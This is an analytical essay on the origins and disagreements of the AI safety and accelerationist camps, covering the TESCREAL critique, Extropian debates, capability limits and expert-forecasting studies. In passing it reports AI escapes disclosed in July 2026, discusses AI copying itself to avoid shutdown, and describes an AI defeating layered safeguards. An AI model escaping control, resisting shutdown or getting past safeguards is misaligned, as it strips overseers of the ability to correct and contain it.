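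Such answers need careful interpretation, because few people would tell a pollster they were against making sure that something is safe, and saying they support it requires no sacrifice. AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important, about level with crime. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks on effective altruism began, but Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay came out in the same fortnight and are at least as likely to have caused the increase.

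The parties did not divide neatly over AI, even though Trump had tried to make it a test of loyalty. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine, also a Republican, asked for a balance between its promise and its risks. In Colorado, a committee that Trump funds attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Bannon wanted Republicans to make more of the issue, and Barack Obama and Bernie Sanders wanted Democrats to do the same.

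### Who should be in charge

In November the AI companies began to argue about whether humans should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, a question the Extropians would have recognised. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would do so, and that in many cases it should. The report also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

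Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for the car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can get out. It becomes less clear as the tasks get bigger. A government might ask an AI to set interest rates, then to draft the budget, then to plan its defence, and each time the AI might do better than the officials it replaces. Each step is a task that voters could in principle take back, but people can still lose control without choosing to, because eventually nobody may understand the decisions well enough to object.

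The employees' reported view resembles Yudkowsky's trust in 1998 that a smarter mind would make better choices, but it need not amount to support for succession. Someone can want a machine to decide things for the benefit of humans, as Yudkowsky did in 2004, without wanting it to replace them. The report does not establish which the employees meant, or how many of them there were. Still, it makes it harder to assume that everyone at the company with the closest ties to the safety camp wants humans to keep control permanently.

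On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Such limits require a way of measuring ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and perplexity is one divided by the average of those probabilities, using the kind of average that multiplies them together and takes a root. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of ½ and ⅛, for example, its perplexity would be

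1 ÷ √(½ × ⅛) = 4.

The model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a minimum score that companies agreed not to go below without new safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

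Kaplan's objection is strong, though any single number would have some version of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were by then arguing about how to measure a limit, which is unusual given that two years earlier OpenAI had opposed a California law that set no limit on capability.

The people who run these companies no longer fit either camp very well:

| Who | Closer to the safety camp | Closer to the accelerationists |
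|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Wants AI's abilities to improve more slowly | Runs a company at the frontier, and says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits |
| Altman | Supports pacing and limits | Opposed SB 1047, and expects progress to stay rapid |
| Brockman | Co-wrote the proposal for limits | Helped to fund Leading the Future |
| Musk | Signed the 2023 pause letter and agreed with Amodei | Started another AI company the month he signed |

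Amodei describes his own position as "a middle way", and he and the other leaders are much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen in their view of the danger. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whether anyone should be building the technology yet. Coxon had the same information as his employers, shared most of their fears and decided that he should not build it. The leaders' case for building it depends on their willingness to hold back a valuable model when the safeguards are not ready. A limit that their rivals had also accepted would show whether they would.

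## The dispute over a common ancestry, 2023–2026

Gebru and Torres have argued since 2023 that AI safety and accelerationism have a common origin. They traced the seven ideologies in their acronym, TESCREAL, back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by influencing who has children. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the online journal First Monday published in April 2024, makes the strongest scholarly case for this view. By contrast, the American officials who attacked AI safety in September 2026 as a product of effective altruism assumed that accelerationists were on the other side.

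### Seven ideologies and a few people

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many AI researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal. They think this goal makes sense mainly as part of a larger hope that superintelligent machines will help people become "posthuman" and settle the universe. They find versions of that hope in all seven ideologies.

| Ideology | Central aim | Some of the people they name |
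|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Overcome human limits with technology | Julian Huxley, Max More, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Expand intelligence and order without limit, with the help of free markets | More, Tom Morrow |
| Singularitarianism | Reach the intelligence explosion | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Spread minds through the universe and redesign it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | Reason better, and so make AI turn out well | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
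| Effective altruism | Do the most good that evidence and calculation allow | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Put the far future first | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

The best evidence that the movements are related is how often the same names recur. In the visualisation group Globaia's digest of the paper, Bostrom appears under four of the seven headings and Yudkowsky under three. The donors also overlap, and include Thiel, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc and is a top donor to MIRI. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

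Nobody seriously disputes this overlap, but it is among founders and donors. Bostrom is both a transhumanist and a longtermist, but that does not make everyone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets a transhumanist. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, describes the acronym more cautiously as a name for "distinct but overlapping communities" whose ideas gave rise to alignment research. The records of the Extropian list support most of this description. Gebru and Torres go further, arguing that the seven still share an aim and that this aim drives the race to build AGI.

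### Cosmism, Russian and modern

Cosmism is the least familiar item on the list. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to bring everyone who had ever died back to life. He regarded death as a defect in nature that science could repair. The Earth would be too small for them all, so they would have to settle other planets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who studied as a teenager in the library where Fyodorov worked, later derived the basic equation of rocket flight. Historians now count both men among the Russian cosmists.

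The acronym refers to a modern version of cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He expected people to merge with technology, leave biology behind if they wished and develop "future magic" that could re-engineer space and time. Goertzel took the name and some of the ideas from the Russians, including the resurrection of the dead, which he predicted people would achieve by "copying them to the future". Fyodorov, an Orthodox Christian, considered resurrection a duty that children owed their parents, whereas Goertzel treats it as one of many future marvels.

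In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres names Russian cosmism as a root of the whole movement. But it is hard to trace how cosmist ideas got from Moscow to California. Goertzel's cosmist manifesto came out ten years after the Singularity Institute was founded, too late to have inspired it.

Goertzel's part in naming the technology both camps are arguing about matters more than his cosmism. In 2007 he and Cassio Pennachin published the first book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, had suggested the phrase. So the technology's usual name came from people who moved in transhumanist circles.

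### The argument from eugenics

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" if it wished. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The University of Fribourg describes him as an unwavering promoter of eugenics even after the Second World War.

This is good evidence about the word "transhumanism" but weaker evidence about the movement. More and Morrow started theirs thirty years later, and its principles owe much more to free markets than to Huxley. Huxley also fits the ancestry that transhumanists prefer. He was the first president of the British Humanist Association, and Bostrom calls transhumanism an outgrowth of "secular humanism and the Enlightenment".

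Besides citing Huxley, Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics. In the first wave, governments decided who was fit to have children, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. The second wave leaves individuals to choose improvements for themselves or their children. Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes persisted, and they cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Other Extropians worried that the press would label transhumanism "neo-eugenics".

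Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages as a postgraduate student. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email. Grba (2025) objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the apology did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Gebru and Torres also point to a metric for scoring people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, it added points for IQ only above 120 and subtracted points for a normal IQ of 100.

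Another of their examples is less damning than it sounds. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the old fear that humanity will become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. But Bostrom added that measured IQ had been rising, and that evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it. It is revealing that he thought the idea respectable enough to list, but he did not treat it as a serious threat.

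The evidence shows that some influential people in these circles held racist or elitist ideas about intelligence, but not that the case for AI safety needs those ideas. The worry that a machine may pursue a goal its makers did not intend would be the same if all humans were equally intelligent. Modern statistics is much more closely related to eugenics than AI safety is. Francis Galton, who introduced the idea of correlation, coined the word "eugenics", and Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher both held a chair of eugenics in London. People still use their methods because they work. A history like this is a good reason to check whether the prejudice survives in current research.

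### What safety researchers study

For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook research on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Silva explains this with an idea from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats white, prosperous people as representative of all humanity. On this view, a harm is called a catastrophe if it threatens that group and "bias" if it affects anyone else.

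The count of eight is weaker evidence than it seems. The models assigned each paper to exactly one class, and their instructions defined ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination, so a paper about racial bias would normally be classed as ethics, however grave the harm. Race was also a rare subject in the rest of the field. Only 254 papers in the whole collection focused on it, and 55% of those appeared at the three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 of the 67,582 papers at the other seven conferences, or roughly one in 600. Machine learning as a whole deserves the criticism, so the neglect can't be due to ancestors that only AI safety has.

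Silva's evidence about companies avoids this problem, because the companies chose their own categories. Most of their safety frameworks require action if a model could help somebody build a weapon or might escape control, but few require any if it treats Black people worse. Nvidia and Cohere are the exceptions, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, thinks the public is too alarmed about AI. A broad definition of safety evidently doesn't depend on whether people fear extinction.

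### Is building AGI itself the mistake?

Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should try to build AGI. They write in their abstract that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". An engineer can test a program that reads chest X-rays, because its job is defined and there are X-rays with known diagnoses to check it against. Nobody can define the job of a machine that is supposed to do anything, so users will always find tasks that the engineer didn't test. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

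This is the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on Huxley or the acronym. AI companies can answer that general systems already exist and can be tested for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking. Such testing helps, but it catches only the dangers somebody thought of in advance. MIRI's researchers would agree with much of this argument, since they also think engineers cannot be confident about what a trained system will do.

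Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That puts Torres much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen on the most urgent practical question. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree later, because Torres objects to the future that superintelligence is supposed to bring, while Yudkowsky objects to building it badly.

### The "family dispute"

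In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written just after the OpenAI board crisis, Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet square. Accelerationism and effective altruism are about an inch apart on it, and AI ethics is three feet away. Torres regards e/acc as a variant of TESCREAL and the quarrel between the two camps as a "family dispute".

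The comparison is mainly between e/acc and longtermism. Both want to maximise something, worthwhile experience for longtermists and energy use for e/acc. Both also want civilisation to spread into space and preserve what Musk calls the "light of consciousness". MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, has warned that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction, and Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos, wrote that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth". Verdon has also said the two movements "align on quite a few things".

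Some of the best support comes from the safety camp. When a Twitter user asked whether there was a name for people who were "e/acc" about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few dangerous uses of AI, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the usual name was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI.

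These similarities are striking, but they don't prove that one set of ideas came from another, and Torres's evidence of actual borrowing is thinner. Verdon said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, so he knew of cosmism and thought he was using it. The cosmist Giulio Prisco called e/acc a new instance of a "common spirit" that also includes extropy, but this describes a resemblance rather than borrowing. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, which shows only that he had heard of the acronym and perhaps enjoyed it.

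The distances on the map also depend on what it measures, which for Torres is how people picture the distant future. If it measured views on whether a government should be able to stop a company from training a model, the camps would be at opposite edges. Torres is right that family disputes can be vicious, but this makes the theory hard to test, because if both agreement and bitter quarrels are evidence that two groups are related, almost nothing could count against the relationship.

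### Respectable transhumanism

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, argues instead that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' hostility to government embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to listen to them. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and promise that new technologies would be safe and shared by everyone.

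Gleiberman describes two ways of following this advice. One was to present the technologies as charity. The Singularity Institute asked in 2002, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry. But anyone who talked like this still sounded like an enthusiast. The second way, which Gleiberman calls inoculation and thinks worked better, was to warn about the technologies while still wanting them. People who admit early that their project has dangers are harder to attack, and they can ask for a say in how governments handle those dangers.

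Some good evidence supports this. Toby Ord, who co-founded effective altruism, defended human enhancement in a 2006 paper with Bostrom, before the movement had a name. Gleiberman also finds that the projects FTX's charitable fund wanted to support in 2022 look a lot like the Extropians' old lists of goals.

The argument is weakest where it treats concern about risk as a new way to present the same ideas. In 1998, four years before Hughes's advice, Bostrom asked the Extropian list to consider delaying the Singularity. Its readers were fellow transhumanists who needed no reassurance. Yudkowsky lost standing among people who built AI when he changed his mind, and Karnofsky began as a critic of Yudkowsky's institute. A Trojan horse would require someone who knew about the deception. It seems more likely that some transhumanists became frightened, and that others noticed the public responded much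 better to fear.

### Becker and the limits of growth

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, brought the idea of a shared ideology to general readers in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Maréchal notes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) that Becker avoids the acronym and speaks of "the ideology of technological salvation". Becker covers Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, the longtermists and Andreessen, as well as Musk's and Jeff Bezos's plans for space. He thinks they all reduce human problems to technical ones and promise an escape from limits, including death. He adds that this outlook suits companies that need to keep growing.

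His best arguments are about physics, and one is that growth cannot go on for ever. Toby Ord puts civilisation's use of power at about 12 trillion watts, and the sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If use grew by 3% a year, people would need the whole output of the sun after

ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 12 trillion) ÷ ln(1.03) ≈ 1,050 years.

Ord also estimates the power available in the entire universe, and demand growing at the same rate would reach that total after about 2,600 years. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach us from the nearest large galaxy, so growth at that pace has to stop long before those 2,600 years are up.

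This is awkward for anyone who promises endless growth, as Beff Jezos and Andreessen do. It matters less to the safety camp, because an AI could be dangerous in 2030 whether or not anyone ever reaches another star.

Maréchal, writing in the same week that the Defense Department posted its slogan against effective altruism, made the opposite accusation, that believers in an "AI cult" were already in power. Maréchal groups this cult with Land and Yarvin's Dark Enlightenment under the name "technofascism". This grouping is hard to reconcile with the record, since the rationalists' best-known writers had rejected neoreaction in 2013 and the government was attacking effective altruists in September 2026. Some very rich people do hold some of these beliefs, and it is reasonable to ask what they will do with their power, but they don't all hold the same ones.

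### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Both assume, for example, that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would be struck by how much the two parties have in common, such as support for voting and the right to criticise rulers, and would need the concept of liberal democracy to make sense of their arguments. Brennan grants that the acronym can help a confused outsider in the same way.

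Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can accept that AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman. The argument that AI is dangerous requires only that powerful AI is coming, that it may not do what people want and that it would be terrible if everyone died. Somebody who wants humans to stay as they are has, if anything, more reason to be afraid. Torres has since denied lumping everyone together, and says that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals are not part of the group.

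A critic could also make the bundle smaller. Grba concentrates on transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the right action produces the greatest sum of well-being). These three do support each other. Bostrom has estimated that 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in the future. If all of them count equally, then cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸ is worth

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁸ = 10¹⁰ lives,

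which is more than the number of people now alive. Torres fears that anyone who accepts this could justify terrible things.

Brennan answers that philosophers mostly treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that a one-in-a-billion chance is hardly anybody's reason for working on AI. People who work on it generally expect powerful AI well before 2100 and think the danger is large, so concern for the eight billion people already alive is reason enough. Brennan is probably right about most of them, but also admits that people who follow strange arguments find it hard to say on what principle they stop, which is less reassuring.

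Transhumanists also replied. Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the TESCREAL thesis is a left-wing conspiracy theory and that it combines philosophies that contradict each other. Hughes, for example, wants democratic governments to regulate and share out new technology, which the early Extropians would have hated. But philosophies that contradict each other can still have a common ancestor, as Protestantism and Catholicism do. The World Transhumanist Association had already condemned the coercion and the racial and class prejudice of the old eugenics movement in its published FAQ. The FAQ is fair evidence of the association's position, but not of what every member thought.

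### Six links

The family tree looks different when each connection has to stand on its own evidence:

| Link | Kind | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians to AI safety | Descent | Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about superintelligence on the list, then led the field's first institutes | Most safety researchers today were never on the list |
| Extropians to e/acc | Mostly resemblance | Both combine boundless growth with faith in markets, and Verdon named his company Extropic | Beff's *Notes* do not mention the Extropians and reject transhumanism |
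| Land to e/acc | Descent, at least in vocabulary | Beff uses Land's phrase "technocapital singularity" and mentions Land in a note | Beff may have met the phrase second-hand, and many supporters want abundance for humans |
| EA to e/acc | Reaction | The name is a parody, and the *Notes* attack EA's "anti-AGI factions" | A parody does not show how much e/acc took from EA's ideas |
| Eugenics to transhumanism | Descent of the word, partly of the ideas | Huxley popularised the word and led the Eugenics Society | The organised movement began thirty years later and favoured individual choice |
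| Machine learning to AI safety | Descent | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew on ordinary engineering, and Silva counts 2,182 safety papers at mainstream and ethics conferences | Two of the authors of *Concrete Problems* had close personal ties to effective altruism |

The thesis of a single family is strongest in the first row and weakest in the second. If e/acc took its picture of capitalism from Land and its name from mocking effective altruism, its connection to the safety camp is more a running argument than a shared origin. The machine-learning row raises a different problem, because it gives the safety camp a source that the acronym leaves out. Someone who began to worry after seeing a program cheat at a boat race may have no opinion about colonising space.

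## Whether ancestry predicts what people believe

On 9 January 2026, four people who had argued about the future on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s met online to debate it again. They were Max More, who founded the movement; the futurist Natasha Vita-More; Anders Sandberg, who went on to study existential risk at Oxford; and Yudkowsky. Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". The four shared early influences, so their differences suggest that such influences don't decide what people later think about AI.

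Yudkowsky argued that anyone who builds a superintelligence by today's methods will kill everybody. Engineers train current systems without understanding how they work inside, and he expected any superintelligence trained this way to end up with goals incompatible with human survival. He argued that giving it many goals wouldn't help, just as Bill Gates wanting many different things doesn't mean he will give you a billion dollars. He wanted the United States and China to agree that nobody would build superintelligence, and to bomb the data centres of any country that broke the agreement.

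More did not say the risk was zero, but he replied that everyone alive is dying of ageing, which AGI might cure, so preventing AGI would also lead to deaths. He thought that only a worldwide authoritarian government could enforce a ban. He also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people. He doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because he thought they were reaching their limits and had done nothing truly new. This last doubt looks weaker now, since METR found later that year that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

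Sandberg's position was in between. He accepted that nobody could prove a powerful AI safe, but hoped that several imperfect safeguards together would be good enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of the time. But an AI that can get past one safeguard may be clever enough to get past the others. If each of the other two then fails half the time, the figure rises to 2.5%. Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually, and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

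Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people make some concessions to machines' preferences, and hoped humans would merge with AI. The website of her Human+ AI Project objects that Yudkowsky's metaphors assume rigid goals and leave out the oversight and feedback that shape real systems.

### Where the four part

Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, quotes Yudkowsky: "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This seems mostly right. He still has some hope for making humans more intelligent, an old Extropian aim. He imagined copying a hundred "extremely paranoid" human minds into software, where they would alter one of their number and check the result before going further. He disagrees with the others about whether a trained machine will predictably end up indifferent to people, and whether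 anyone will get a second chance if it does. If More agreed with him on both points, the argument from ageing would fail, because the AI meant to save people from ageing would kill them.

Differences in values account for a small part of the disagreement. Max More regards a government powerful enough to stop AI everywhere as a threat comparable to extinction. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly in the "hardline pro-AI camp", Yudkowsky would call his treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.

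Their common background shaped some of their views. All four treat superintelligence as a serious prospect, and none of them thinks that improving the human body or mind is wrong in itself. But that background didn't determine how fast they think AI should be developed, and other transhumanists disagree just as widely. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction* sorts their positions into five groups, with Andreessen's followers in one and Bostrom and Yudkowsky in another that wants to slow or stop development. Bostrom fits that group less well since his 2026 paper, which often favours reaching superintelligence quickly and pausing afterwards. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking*, objected that an essay by More implied there were only two choices, stopping AI or hurrying to enjoy its benefits.

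### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI after decades of developing it. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He changed his mind because copies of one neural network can each study different material and then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections, whereas two people can share knowledge only as fast as they can talk. Bengio has said that he did not worry much about losing control of human-level AI because it seemed so distant, until ChatGPT made him think it could come sooner.

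They had some contact with the safety camp before they came to agree with it. Bengio spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017, three years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. The arguments had been available to both men for years without alarming them much, and they became more worried because the machines changed. Their agreement with the safety camp is therefore better evidence than agreement between two people who learned the argument on the same forum, though weaker than if they had never heard it.

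Yann LeCun had the same training and saw the same machines. He worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, yet he thinks the danger is negligible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe and gives 0% for LeCun and about 50% for Hinton. Paul Christiano, who came to the subject through AI safety, is also at about 50%. (The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Hinton has also given lower ones.)

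| Shared background | Much more worried about AI | Much less worried, or more worried about restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The Extropians' mailing list | Yudkowsky | More |
| Neural-network research | Hinton, Bengio | LeCun |
| Early investment in DeepMind | Tallinn | Thiel |

Anyone who looks for such pairs will find them. They refute the idea that origins determine what people believe, but only a count would show how often people depart from their origins.

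### Eight weeks of argument

Several researchers have recorded people's jobs, estimates, co-authors or arguments, but none directly traced where each person's ideas came from.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, came closest to testing whether the two sides could persuade each other. In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The worried group were all experts in the field, whom staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and other effective altruists had recommended. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change somebody's mind. The institute published the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in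 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises it, and gives these median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the other side's arguments. To reach 20%, a sceptic who ended at 0.12% would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, by the odds form of Bayes' theorem that rationalists use. Each group could summarise the other's case, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well. Neither does laziness, since the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

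The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed over how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their forecasts of harm over the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, including harm well short of extinction.

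The sceptics based their forecasts on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in long theoretical arguments. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an outside evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

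The project can't separate belief from social circle, because the institute found the worried participants largely through effective altruism. One finding hints that social circles have an influence, since a highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be conformity, but it may also be sensible, because a well-informed friend's change of mind is evidence.

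The failure to persuade extended beyond one small group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who thought AI would remain a tool without its own goals also tended to think that its makers could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as more like a species, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and tended to favour caution.

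Many respondents knew little about the safety camp's ideas. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different final goals would all seek things like survival and resources. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

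The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with the other:

0.23² ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

Even that 5% could arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field also tested the idea by giving respondents one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, including extracts from Stuart Russell and from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None of the passages changed opinions much. A short extract can't teach much, but the superforecasters had spent about 80 hours learning about the subject, and their opinions barely changed either.

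Occupation mattered more. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But at most ten safety researchers took part, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven. Most came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. People who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so the survey can't show that the job, or the people they met there, made them afraid.

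### Who works with whom

Separate traditions may be easier to see in the split between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled their authors by the vocabulary they used. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

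Other results weaken the case that the two fields are completely separate. About half of these authors had used both vocabularies and so belonged to neither pure group. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still almost 53% when the labels were shuffled. Most of that dependence on a few people therefore comes from the structure of the whole network rather than from the divide.

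*Views on AI aren't binary* gives a reason to expect beliefs to divide somewhat by intellectual ancestry. Ethics research grew out of work on algorithmic bias and social studies of science, while alignment research drew on control theory and a community worried about extinction. The paper suggests that differences in background and privilege may partly explain what each group values. But it also traces the quarrel partly to a difference in belief about how likely it is that anyone will build an AI nobody can control.

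Co-authorship data can't show whether people took on their colleagues' views or chose colleagues who already shared theirs. The data are also of very little use for studying accelerationists, whose best-known arguments appeared in manifestos and podcasts.

### What people argue about

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract premises and conclusions from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. For existential risk, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

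| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the rest. In one of their examples, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree over whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether helpful AIs could contain the damage if another AI went wrong. Sandberg and Yudkowsky had earlier disagreed over almost the same questions.

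People often leave their values unstated, so a transcript could make them seem to agree more than they do. Koçak and colleagues tried to correct for this by having the models fill in missing premises, and 42.5% of the value premises were unstated in the original conversations. That helps, but a model can infer only the values an argument needs, not the ones that drew the speaker to it. The researchers make no claim about why anyone holds a view. A guest who feared losing an investment would still talk about forecasts, because a personal financial loss doesn't persuade an audience.

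### Weighing the explanations

Beliefs about how AI will behave predict people's positions better than anything else in this evidence. The four Extropians, the forecasters and the podcast guests all divided mainly over such beliefs. This explanation is partly circular, because anyone who expects AI to be uncontrollable will worry about it. It also leaves open why equally well-informed people expect AI to behave so differently.

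Money explains people's public positions better than it explains their private beliefs. Companies and investors have mostly opposed rules that would burden them, but some of their employees supported SB 1047, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic without waiting for his shares. In Field's survey, people in industry were only slightly more dismissive than academics. However, none of these studies recorded who owned shares, and people can sincerely come to believe what benefits them financially, including researchers who depend on grants from donors who fear AI.

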